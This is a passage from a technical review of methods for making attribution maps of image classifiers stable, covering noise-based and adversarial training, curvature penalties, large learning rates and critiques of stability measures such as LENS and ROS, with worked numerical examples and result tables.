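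The first part is the error of the blurred model S_σ, and the second is the variance of the score over noisy copies. A ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000x) makes the slope swing between −1 and 1 but adds only about 0.0000005 to the variance. With σ = 0.2, the approximate formula gives an average penalty of 0.02, which is 40,000 times too high, because it assumes the gradient hardly changes over the distance σ. Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that such fluctuations cause the scatter in gradient maps. If they do, and if they barely affect the score, noise-based training barely penalises them. However, the maps of their noise-trained network did look cleaner.

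Noise-based training can make separate training runs reach the same weights, which no average over a single network's maps can do. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, and the label is their common value. Every linear model with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, so one run might end at the weights (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Independent noise of variance σ² on each input adds a penalty of σ²(w₁² + w₂²), which is σ² for either of these models and σ²/2 for (½, ½). Every run then reaches the same solution, with two equal weights slightly below ½.

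### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random noise with a perturbation chosen to raise the loss as much as possible within a small bound. It usually searches for this perturbation, separately for each training image, by taking several gradient steps and pulling the perturbation back inside the bound after each one. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image.

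Write ℓ(x) for the loss. If no input value may change by more than ε, the worst perturbation is, to first order, ε times the sign of each derivative, and the loss becomes

ℓ(x) + ε × Σ|∂ℓ/∂xᵢ|

Adversarial training also penalises slope, a connection Wang and colleagues take from earlier work on adversarial examples. They argue that training for steady attribution maps should therefore make predictions harder to attack as well.

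The sum of absolute values explains much of what adversarial training does to maps. Random changes of typical size ε alter the loss by about ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient. The sum can be √n times that length, or 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image, so even an invisible perturbation can strongly affect training. A penalty on absolute values also tends to push small entries to zero, whereas a squared penalty mostly shrinks the large ones. The absolute penalty therefore favours sparse maps, in which a few pixels have most of the total score. But it doesn't settle the example with two identical inputs, because |w₁| + |w₂| is 1 no matter how the weight is divided between them.

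The ImageNet comparison by Bansal and colleagues suggests that adversarial training also makes the gradient vary less around each image. Changing the number of noisy copies used for SmoothGrad altered the maps of adversarially trained networks far less than those of ordinary ones, and a map's sampling error depends on how much the gradients of its noisy copies differ.

Bhusal and colleagues found a less favourable result with relative output stability (ROS). On each of three datasets, they trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network, and an adversarially trained network with an extra smoothing step inside it. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if one pixel has the whole score. The values below are for gradient maps of 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The accuracies are for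 unperturbed test images.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FashionMNIST, ROS (lower is steadier) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| FashionMNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
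| Imagenette, Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette, ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and raised ROS on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps of adversarially trained networks can fluctuate even when the logits barely change.

ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, so it can also rise when maps become steadier. Suppose that after adversarial training, the same perturbation changes the map by 30 percent less and the logits by 50 percent less. ROS then increases by 40 percent. Scores near zero inflate ROS, which puts sparse maps at a further disadvantage. Under random input noise, the adversarially trained networks had steadier maps on every dataset, as measured by SSIM.

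### Smoothing inside the network

The extra step in the third network blurs its feature maps, which show where a layer detected each pattern. Bhusal and colleagues place it after the first block of layers:

1. Blur each feature map with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter.
2. Mix the blurred maps with learned weights.
3. Add the result to the original, unblurred maps.

Because the blur is part of the model, the gradient map still describes that model exactly, unlike a finished map whose neighbouring pixels are then averaged. But the third step also passes on the unblurred maps, so the block makes smoothness more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

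For gradient maps, the block reversed 65 percent of the rise in ROS on FashionMNIST and 79 percent on Imagenette, but only 5 percent on CIFAR-10. The evidence for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 is unclear because the paper gives two values for the smoothed network. If 4.36 is correct, the block reverses about half of the rise from 4.25 to 4.48, but if 4.16 is correct, the smoothed network is steadier than the ordinary one.

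The type of filter matters too. Replacing each value with the mean of its neighbours lowered the ROS of gradient maps on Imagenette to 2.52, below that of the ordinary network. A median filter raised the ROS of integrated gradients on FashionMNIST to 11.94, from 9.19 with adversarial training alone.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The smoothed network's maps were the easiest to understand for 58 percent of the students, the adversarially trained network's for 27 percent and the ordinary network's for 15 percent. The students also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each map made them trust the network's classification. The average was 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for the smoothed ones. The images came from FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where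 the ordinary networks are about 10 percentage points more accurate than the other two, so the maps led the students to trust the less accurate networks more.

### Penalising curvature directly

Since the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian limits how fast the gradient map can change, one could simply penalise that eigenvalue during training. In a ReLU network, however, the second derivatives of the class scores are zero inside each linear piece, so there is nothing for the penalty to reduce. Wang and colleagues use the curvature of the training loss instead. The loss is curved even where the scores are linear, because it passes them through softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. Its Hessian is approximately

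W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

where the columns of W are the gradients of the class scores and p is the vector of class probabilities. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization, adds a multiple of this matrix's largest eigenvalue to the loss.

With two classes, the eigenvalue is

p(1 − p) × ‖∇(S₁ − S₂)‖²

where p is now the probability of the first class. This is again a squared slope, weighted by how uncertain the network is. The weight is 0.25 when p is ½ and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the penalty has little effect on images that the network classifies with confidence.

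If the noise is too small to take the input out of its linear piece, noise-based training adds σ²/2 times the sum of the same matrix's eigenvalues to the usual classification loss. With two classes, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so the two methods impose the same penalty up to a constant. Neither penalty directly accounts for the gradient jumps at the borders between linear pieces, which cause all the changes in a class-score gradient map in a ReLU network. Wang and colleagues mention another method that pushes these borders away from the training images, but note that such provable defences don't yet scale to large models.

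Wang and colleagues tested their penalty by attacking the maps of 500 CIFAR-10 images. The maps were far steadier than those of an ordinary network on nearly all measures, and about as steady as those of an adversarially trained one, sometimes more so. The comparison with adversarial training depended on how strong that training was, so it does not establish a general ranking. A third method, IG-NORM, which was designed to make integrated gradients robust, gave the steadiest maps, but it took longer to train and reduced accuracy more. Its results were also sensitive to the starting weights, so Wang and colleagues reported the best of several attempts.

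### Training on the map itself

Erion and colleagues make the attribution map part of the training objective. Their attribution prior expresses a belief about what a good map looks like, and for images the belief is that neighbouring pixels should have similar scores. If Aᵢⱼ is the score in row i and column j, the penalty is

Σ |Aᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Aᵢ,ⱼ| + |Aᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Aᵢ,ⱼ|

summed over all pixels and training images. They compute the scores with expected gradients. One random baseline per image is enough during training, because the errors average out over many images, so each training step needs only one additional gradient computation.

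They trained a small network on handwritten digits and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10. In the examples they show, the maps were visibly smoother and often followed the object more closely. With Gaussian noise in the test images, the networks trained with the prior kept more of their accuracy than the ordinary networks, although neither had seen noisy images in training. On CIFAR-10, the network with the prior was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one at high noise levels. Applying the same penalty to plain gradient maps didn't give this robustness.

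On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 93 to 85 percent, so the error rate more than doubled. Erion and colleagues had chosen the penalty strength that made the maps smoothest while keeping accuracy within 10 percent of the ordinary network's. When they allowed a drop of only 1 percent, robustness improved modestly.

A smooth map can still be unstable, because the penalty compares pixels within one map, while stability depends on how much the map changes between similar inputs. For example, the one-dimensional maps (0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0) both have a penalty of 4, so the penalty does not increase if a small change in the input turns one into the other. Halving every score also halves the penalty without changing the pattern. The robustness to noise shows that the prior changed the network's predictions, but is only indirect evidence that the maps became more stable.

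### Large learning rates

All these methods change the training data, the architecture or the loss. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) change only the learning rate, η. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples and moves the weights a step in the opposite direction. η sets the size of the step. They raise it almost to the point where training breaks down and call the effect implicit curvature regularization. The only noise comes from the choice of batches, as in ordinary training.

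The argument begins with the weights. For a single weight θ with loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature, the gradient is hθ, so each step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. The weight settles at the minimum only if h is below 2/η, because above that each step overshoots by more than the last. A learning rate of 0.005 allows curvatures up to 400, and 0.5 only up to 4. A similar result for networks limits the total curvature over all the weights to 2/η.

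To get from weights to inputs, consider a single unit S = g(w·x). Its derivative with respect to the weights is g′x, and with respect to the inputs it is g′w. Hence

‖∂S/∂x‖² = ‖∂S/∂w‖² / c, where c = ‖x‖²/‖w‖²

In a deep network, c is a sum over the layers and the equality becomes an upper bound. For squared error, the two steps together imply that the squared slope with respect to the input is at most 2/(cη). When the network fits the data almost perfectly, this squared slope is also the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian, so Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the result as a limit on curvature.

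They make three assumptions:

- Training has nearly converged to a stable solution.
- The loss has second derivatives with respect to both weights and inputs.
- The quantity c does not fall as the learning rate rises.

They checked the last assumption on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, and c did rise with the learning rate. But in transformers, they found that the weights that control attention grow with the learning rate, which tends to lower c.

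Even under these assumptions, the proof shows only that a larger learning rate lowers the upper limit on input curvature, not that the curvature itself falls. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the distance between the curvature and its limit shrinks as the learning rate rises, but this works against their conclusion, because the curvature can then rise while the limit falls. For example, if the limit falls from 10 to 5 and the distance shrinks from 8 to 1, the curvature rises from 2 to 4. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

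They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on Imagenette. For 500 images, they searched for the small perturbation that most changed the direction of the gradient map. They measured sensitivity as the distance between the original and perturbed maps after scaling both to length 1, so it is 0 if the direction stays the same and 2 if it reverses. Their maps are gradients of the log-probability, not of the class score.

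| Training method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the squared input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| ReLU replaced by a smoother function after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

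On the ResNet-50, the higher learning rate reduced the typical rotation of the map from about 36 degrees to 6, with no extra computation per training step. The gradient penalty did about as well but took roughly four times as long. The last row shows why networks shouldn't be judged by stability alone. After the replacement, the ResNet-50's maps were almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy on the ten classes was no better than chance.

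The setup of the comparison favours the high learning rate, which was 0.5 for the ResNet-50. The ordinary network and all the alternatives used 0.005, because several of them diverged at higher rates. Accuracy may therefore have risen from 77 to 83 percent only because 0.005 was a poor choice. Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3 percent on the same dataset with a smaller ordinary network. The adversarial training was also very weak, with perturbations of at most 0.0001. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once the loss reached a set level, so that they could compare networks with a similar fit.

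The result also varied between attribution methods. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the high learning rate lowered sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 for gradient maps but raised it from 0.11 to 0.14 for integrated gradients and from 0.06 to 0.13 for DeepLIFT. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch on small datasets and left ImageNet and pre-trained transformers to future work.

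### Why attention maps are different

A vision transformer divides an image into patches. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information passes to each patch from every other patch, and some users treat these weights as an attribution map. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that large learning rates can make such maps less stable. A larger learning rate increases the scores that go into softmax, and larger scores concentrate the weights on fewer patches. Suppose two patches have scores of 0.1 and −0.1, and so weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A perturbation that swaps the scores moves each weight by 0.1. If the scores are 20 times as large, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the same swap moves almost all the attention from one patch to the other.

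They express this in terms of entropy, which is highest when the weights are all equal and falls as they concentrate. The lower the entropy a layer can reach, the further apart two of its possible attention maps can be. Again, this is an upper limit, and it doesn't show how far an attack will move the map.

In the Imagenette experiments, the sensitivity of the final layer's attention map stayed at 0.14 with the high learning rate, but maps that combine several layers became less stable. The sensitivity of attention rollout, which follows attention from layer to layer, rose from 0.12 to 0.35. For a smaller transformer on CIFAR-10, however, the sensitivity of the final layer's map fell from 0.91 to almost zero, so the improvement sometimes carries over.

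Mehrpanah and colleagues then replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1. On Imagenette, the high learning rate now reduced the sensitivity of the final layer's map from 0.47 to 0.33 and that of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. But both maps were still less stable than those of the softmax network trained at the low rate, which scored 0.14 and 0.12. The sensitivity of a third kind of map, which multiplies attention by its gradient, rose from 0.73 to 1.01. The improvement appeared with only one of the activation functions they tried. They acknowledge that changing the attention mechanism rules out reusing the weights of existing transformers.

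### The cost in accuracy and the ImageNet results

Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy even when the perturbations are tiny. In the Imagenette experiment of Bhusal and colleagues, it allowed changes of only one intensity level out of 255. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 96.3 to 70.8 percent, and to 66.6 percent with the smoothing block. Accuracy on adversarially perturbed images rose from 1.6 to 12.2 percent, and to 13.5 percent with the block. A hospital using such a network would get steadier maps but many more wrong diagnoses.

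Retraining also doesn't help someone explain a decision that a deployed network has already made. Bansal and colleagues found that a network and its adversarially trained counterpart can have very different gradient maps. The retrained network's map is therefore a poor substitute for the original's.

Adversarial training also doesn't make every kind of map more stable. In an ImageNet comparison by Kamath and colleagues, it raised the top-k intersection between original and perturbed maps from 0.291 to 0.557 for DeepLIFT, but lowered it from 0.264 to 0.195 for integrated gradients. Some of that drop could come from scores moving to a neighbouring pixel, which top-k intersection counts as lost. It may also be because adversarial training controls the slope near the training images, while integrated gradients also use the slope along the whole line from the baseline. However, DeepLIFT's maps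 became more stable even though it also depends on a distant baseline.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found the opposite for integrated gradients on smaller datasets, where adversarial training reduced the method's sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.04 on Imagenette and from 0.11 to 0.07 on CIFAR-10. Their measure compares the direction of the whole map, while top-k intersection uses only the positions of the highest scores. The datasets, attacks and training settings also differ, so we can't tell from these results which difference reverses the effect.

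## The case that the measures exaggerate the instability

Kamath and colleagues argue that much of the reported fragility comes from how researchers compare maps. Because top-k intersection counts only exact positions, harmless random noise can look like a successful attack. In one example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the integrated gradients before and after random noise looked alike but shared fewer than 70 percent of their top pixels. They also object that the top pixels are often concentrated in one small part of an image, which makes them easier to displace.

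### Overlap with a tolerance

Their alternative, LENS (short for "locality-sensitive"), accepts near misses. Let T be the top k pixels of the original map and T′ those of the perturbed map. Let N(T) contain every pixel that is at most w rows and w columns away from some pixel in T. Then

LENS precision = |T ∩ N(T′)| / k

LENS recall = |T′ ∩ N(T)| / k

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. Recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With w = 0, both equal top-k intersection. A larger w widens the windows, which can raise both measures but never lower them, so a rise alone is not evidence that two maps agree.

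Under the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, allowing top pixels to match within one pixel raised the overlap between original and attacked integrated gradients maps, measured as precision, from near 40 percent to above 90 percent on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On MNIST, precision was 94 percent but recall was only 62 percent, so 38 percent of the attacked map's top pixels had no original top pixel nearby. Recall on FashionMNIST was 91 percent.

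Precision can be high because many pixels may match the same neighbour. If the original top 1,000 pixels form a compact patch, 21 well-placed pixels can cover it with 7 × 7 windows. The other 979 top pixels could move anywhere, and precision would still be 1.

Geneticists have a similar problem when they compare lists of selected genes, because two different genes can carry almost the same information. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) solves it by allowing each feature to match at most one feature in the other list, a rule that would also work for pixels.

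Researchers still measure exact overlap, sometimes with units larger than pixels. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), which studies attacks on models that combine images and text, compares the top-ranked image patches, so a shift within one patch does not change the measured overlap.

### Choosing spread-out pixels

To deal with crowding, Kamath and colleagues select the top pixels differently:

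1. Choose the pixel with the highest score.
2. Exclude every pixel in the window around it.
3. Choose the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and repeat until there are k pixels.

They claim that this gives the highest total score of any set of k pixels with the required spacing, but it doesn't always. In a row with scores 5, 6, 5, 0, 0, with a window of three pixels and k = 2, the procedure chooses the 6, which excludes both 5s, and then a 0, for a total of 6. The two 5s total 10. If the middle score were 5.1 instead of 6, a drop to 4.9 would change the selection from the middle pixel to its two neighbours.

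For integrated gradients on ImageNet, with an ordinary ResNet-50 and random noise, top-k intersection was 0.264. LENS recall with a three-pixel tolerance was 0.715, and choosing spread-out pixels raised it to 0.838. The exact overlap of the spread-out pixels was 0.237, so the higher score depends on the tolerance rather than on the same pixels reappearing.

With SqueezeNet, Kamath and colleagues also compared random noise with two attacks from Ghorbani and colleagues:

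| Change to the input | Exact overlap | Recall, 3 pixels | Precision, 3 pixels | Recall, spread-out | Precision, spread-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.313 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Attack on the top pixels | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.319 | 0.730 | 0.746 |
| Attack on the centre of mass | 0.087 | 0.399 | 0.208 | 0.722 | 0.711 |

The tolerance supports their objection for random noise, which mostly moves top pixels by three positions or fewer, but not for the attacks, which move most of them further. Only the spread-out scores make the attacked maps look fairly stable.

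### The score of two unrelated maps

Kamath and colleagues do not report what two unrelated maps would score. On ImageNet, such maps would score about 2 percent for exact overlap. With a three-pixel tolerance, each top pixel has a 7 × 7 window, and 1,000 such windows can cover up to 49,000 pixels. That is nearly all of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or of the 51,529 in the 227 × 227 images that Kamath and colleagues describe.

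Suppose that two unrelated maps have their top pixels scattered at random over a 227 × 227 image. The probability that a top pixel of one map has no top pixel of the other in its window is about

(1 − 1000/51,529)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.38

so the expected LENS score is 0.62. For MNIST, with 100 top pixels among 784 and a one-pixel tolerance, the same calculation gives about 0.69 after allowing for the edges. The recall of 0.62 on attacked MNIST images is lower than that.

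The chance level is higher when the pixels are spread out, because the selection limits how much their windows overlap. The total area of the 1,000 windows is 95 percent of the image. If the scores are random, subtracting the overlaps between pairs of windows removes about 22 percentage points, and correcting for overlaps among three adds back about 1. After allowing for windows cut off at the edges, about 73 percent of the image is covered, so two unrelated maps would score about 0.73.

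To correct for chance, one can compute (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 on average for unrelated maps and 1 for identical ones. Applied to exact overlap, this is the same as Kuncheva's stability measure, which appears in the survey *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010). The ResNet-50 results for integrated gradients under random noise then become:

| Score | Reported | Chance, scattered maps | Corrected |
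|---|---|---|---|
| Exact overlap | 0.264 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Recall, 3 pixels | 0.715 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Recall, 3 pixels, spread-out | 0.838 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

On this assumption, the whole gain from the three-pixel tolerance disappears. But top pixels are rarely scattered so evenly. If each map's top 1,000 pixels formed a compact square, the windows would cover less than 3 percent of the image, and the chance level would be about 0.03. The attacked SqueezeNet maps scored between 0.21 and 0.40 with the plain tolerance, which suggests their top pixels were clustered. The true chance level for the plain tolerance is therefore probably well below 0.62, and some of the rise from 0.264 to 0.715 reflects real agreement.

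Clustering matters less for spread-out pixels, because the selection breaks clusters up. There the attacked maps scored 0.71 to 0.75, and the estimated chance level is 0.73, so these scores can't distinguish an attacked map from an unrelated one. The same seems to hold for the Flower dataset of 128 × 128 photographs. If both the selection and the tolerance use 5 × 5 windows, unrelated maps would score about 0.95. Attacked maps scored 0.948 for recall and 0.956 for precision.

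Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate the chance level by drawing many random sets of features and averaging their scores. In their comparison of stability measures, the only measure without a correction for chance behaved very differently from the rest. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists such a correction among the properties that a stability measure should have. For attribution maps, estimating the chance level by comparing the maps of different photographs would preserve clustering, which drawing single pixels at random would ignore.

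Measures of other qualities of a map need similar checks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a map assigning every pixel the maximum score can get the best possible result on one common test of explanations.

### The human survey

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps. Each question showed a photograph from the Flower dataset with two integrated gradients maps, one from the original photograph and one from a perturbed copy. The maps appeared in random order, and participants weren't told which was which. They could choose one of five answers:

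1. Both maps explain the image well and are similar.
2. Both explain it well but are dissimilar.
3. Only the original map explains it well, and the other is different.
4. Only the perturbed map explains it well, and the other is different.
5. Neither explains it well.

Kamath and colleagues counted answers 1, 2 and 4 as agreement with LENS and answer 3 as agreement with top-k intersection. They left out answer 5. The main result was 70 percent agreement with LENS and 30 percent with top-k intersection.

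This is weak evidence, because three of the four counted answer options favour LENS, so random answering would have produced a 75 to 25 split. Only the first option means the participant found the maps similar, which is what a high LENS score is supposed to indicate. In one question, more than half of the answers counted for LENS came from people who preferred the attacked map.

The survey report doesn't give the number of participants, but the unrounded percentages, 70.37 and 29.63, match 19 and 8 people out of 27. In another question about an attacked image, 81 percent of answers counted in favour of LENS, although LENS precision was only 0.52, compared with 0.93 in the headline question. For random noise, the share was 94 percent. This is the survey's best support for the view that exact overlap makes random noise look too damaging, though even here the combined category doesn't show how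 many people found the maps similar.

### Should the map have changed?

A second criticism is that a map may change because the model's behaviour has changed, as a faithful map should. Agarwal and colleagues introduced relative output stability (ROS) for this reason. They give the example of a small network trained on points arranged in circles. Some slightly perturbed points kept their predicted class, but their hidden-layer values moved close to those of the other class.

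They therefore add relative representation stability, which divides the same numerator as ROS by the relative change in the hidden-layer values. A third measure, relative input stability, divides it by the relative change in the input.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods, including random scores as a control, on three tabular datasets covering loan applicants, criminal defendants and adults with known incomes. The models were logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. For each dataset and model, they perturbed each of 100 test cases 50 times. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, beating the other methods by an average of 12.7 percent.

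The test conditions favoured SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's noise level was 0.05, the same value Agarwal and colleagues used to perturb the continuous features, so it averaged over much the same variation as the test introduced. The models were also far smaller than image classifiers.

Dividing by the change in the model's logits can reverse a comparison between two networks, but it matters less for comparing explanation methods. For a given network and perturbed input, the logits change by the same amount for every explanation method. If SmoothGrad's map changes relatively less than the gradient map for every perturbation, SmoothGrad has the lower instability whatever the denominator. The denominator can alter the ranking only by changing which perturbation gives the largest ratio.

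The relative measures also don't lower the instability score for attacks that change the map but leave the output almost unchanged. ROS divides by the change in output, so a very small output change makes the score higher.

### Similar inputs defined by the model

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, build the model's output into the definition of similar inputs. If F(x) is the logit of the predicted class, an input x′ counts as similar to x when

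|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

Their score, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ between the maps of similar inputs. Lower is better.

They object to random noise because it often changes the prediction. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the images with uniform noise of up to 0.05, and about 85 percent with noise of up to 0.06. They instead train a generative adversarial network for each image. Its generator produces new images, and its discriminator is trained to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original. Additional terms in the generator's loss control the logit and encourage the same predicted class. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

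The generated images meet the definition only loosely. Kiourti and colleagues set no explicit limit ρ on the input distance, and they chose δ = 5. If one logit falls by 5 and the others stay the same, the odds of that class against any other fall by a factor of about 150. Their formula for the logit term also penalises images whose logit has fallen by less than δ, which pushes the output away from the original.

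Attribution maps can correctly differ between two inputs even when the outputs are equal. The product x₁x₂ has the same output at (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0), but its gradient map correctly reverses the ranking of the variables. OSR treats this reversal as a lack of robustness.

Kiourti and colleagues trained one good and one poor network on each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 percent. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for the good and the poor network. An older measure, which compares an input's map with those of nearby training examples, ranked them differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it put integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the poor one.

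They take the constant ranking as evidence that OSR measures the method rather than the network. But OSR is an unnormalised distance, so dividing every score by ten also divides OSR by ten. A method that always produces small scores would rank well on any network. Differences in scale between the methods could therefore produce the constant ranking.

SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. The fidelity test replaces random sets of pixels with baseline values and correlates the fall in the logit with the sum of those pixels' scores. For a linear model, replacing pixel i lowers the logit by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is the pixel's integrated gradients score, while its SmoothGrad score is wᵢ. The test therefore favours methods that multiply by xᵢ − bᵢ, and SmoothGrad's low fidelity may be due as much to the lack of this factor as to the averaging.

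### How the measure changes the benefit of averaging

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. These are the ImageNet results of Kamath and colleagues for random noise and ResNet-50:

| Map and training | Exact overlap | Recall, 3 pixels | Recall, 3 pixels, spread-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, ordinary | 0.383 | 0.788 | 0.829 |
| Gradient times input, ordinary | 0.332 | 0.777 | 0.866 |
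| Integrated gradients, ordinary | 0.264 | 0.715 | 0.838 |
| GradientSHAP, ordinary | 0.229 | 0.651 | 0.810 |
| Integrated gradients, adversarially trained | 0.195 | 0.734 | 0.858 |

With a three-pixel tolerance, adversarial training made integrated gradients slightly more stable, so much of the apparent harm came from attributions shifting to nearby pixels. The plain gradient map did better than integrated gradients on the first two measures but worse on the third. Gradient times input is a fairer comparison because it also multiplies by pixel values, and it did better than integrated gradients on all three. Averaging along the line from the baseline therefore brought no visible gain in this test. GradientSHAP, which also averages over random baselines, did worse than integrated gradients, though its random draws add some variation.

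Kamath and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, so their results don't show how much of its advantage would remain under a score that tolerates small shifts. The advantage should remain if noise averaging mainly prevents top pixels from moving long distances, but shrink if it mainly prevents moves to neighbouring positions, because a tolerant score doesn't penalise those moves.

Unnormalised distances such as OSR have the opposite bias. They can make averaging look too good, because the attribution scores shrink when the averaged gradients partly cancel. Top-k intersection, LENS, rank correlation and ROS don't depend on the overall size of the scores.

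Whether averaging over neighbouring pixels improves the map or makes the measure more lenient is only a matter of description. The LENS version of Spearman's correlation smooths both maps and then computes the ordinary correlation. A researcher who smooths the maps first and then reports the ordinary correlation gets the same number, but would present it as evidence of a more stable explanation.

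## Whether averaging and noise-based training add up

Someone who has trained a network with noise can still average its attribution maps. Papers sometimes call the two remedies orthogonal. Mehrpanah and colleagues, for example, write that smoothing maps after training is orthogonal to optimization, the process that sets the network's weights. "Orthogonal" can mean several things here, and each meaning needs different evidence.

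It can mean that the methods apply at different stages. This is true by construction, because noise-based training ends before anyone computes a map, and SmoothGrad doesn't change the model's weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues' remark supports only this meaning. They use it to explain why their theory covers training and they study smoothing only in the experiments.

The word can also mean that the methods act on different quantities, which is partly false. SmoothGrad averages gradients and noise-based training reduces errors on noisy inputs, but both suppress rapid variation in the gradient. If one has already removed most of that variation, the other can remove little more.

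In the strongest sense, combining averaging with noise-based training means that their benefits add up. Only measurements can show whether they do, and the answer depends on whether the scale is additive or multiplicative. Suppose averaging and training each halve the distance a map moves. Adding the two reductions would mean the map doesn't move at all, while multiplying the two factors would mean it moves a quarter as far as before.

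### A gradient with a ripple

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 × sin(20x) rises steadily with a small ripple on top. Its gradient is 1 + 2cos(20x), which swings by 2 around an average of 1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 multiplies the swing by exp(−20² × 0.1²/2) = 0.135. Suppose that training can halve the ripple:

| Remedy | Swing of the gradient | Gradient at x = 0 | Gradient at x = 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|
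| Neither | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Averaging | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Training | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.135 | 1.135 | 0.865 |

The reductions from averaging and noise-based training multiply, so training removes 1.00 from the swing of the plain map but only 0.135 from that of the averaged map. Doing both gives the steadiest map, but someone who already averages gains little from retraining.

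Training and averaging can even be the same operation. Suppose the labels follow f exactly, the inputs are spread evenly, and the network learns from inputs with added noise of standard deviation s. Given a noisy input, the network can't know which original it came from. With squared error, its best prediction is the average label of all the possible originals, which is f blurred by the training noise. SmoothGrad then blurs the result again, and the ripple shrinks by

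exp(−k²s²/2) × exp(−k²σ²/2) = exp(−k²(s² + σ²)/2)

with k = 20 here. The two remedies together equal a single average with noise √(s² + σ²). Training noise of 0.059 would halve the ripple, and combining it with σ = 0.1 gives a total of 0.116. We could therefore get the same map from the ordinary network by raising SmoothGrad's noise from 0.1 to 0.116. The difference is that retraining also removes half the ripple from the deployed network's predictions.

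In image classification, the labels rarely contain such ripples, since a photograph and a slightly noisy copy have the same label. Any ripples then come from how the network interpolates between training images. The formula doesn't determine how much of this rippling training noise removes.

The two reductions can also come close to adding up if the gradient contains both slow and fast ripples. The function x + 0.5 × sin(2x) + 0.001 × sin(1000x) has the gradient 1 + cos(2x) + cos(1000x), in which the two ripples are equally large. Averaging with σ = 0.1 removes the fast ripple and keeps 98 percent of the slow one. Noise-based training penalises the variance of the score over noisy copies, and with the same amount of noise the slow ripple adds nearly 10,000 times as much variance as the fast one. If training halves the slow ripple and leaves the fast one unchanged, the gradient's largest swing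 around 1 falls from 2 to 1.5 with training alone, to 0.98 with averaging alone and to 0.49 with both. The separate reductions of 0.50 and 1.02 sum to 1.52, and the joint reduction is 1.51.

Even where the reductions only multiply, training reduces the number of noisy copies that averaging needs. For the original ripple, the average over 50 copies has a sampling error of about 0.2, nearly as large as the 0.27 that averaging leaves. Halving the ripple halves this error, so 13 copies then give the same error as 50 did before. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that the number of copies matters much less on adversarially trained networks.

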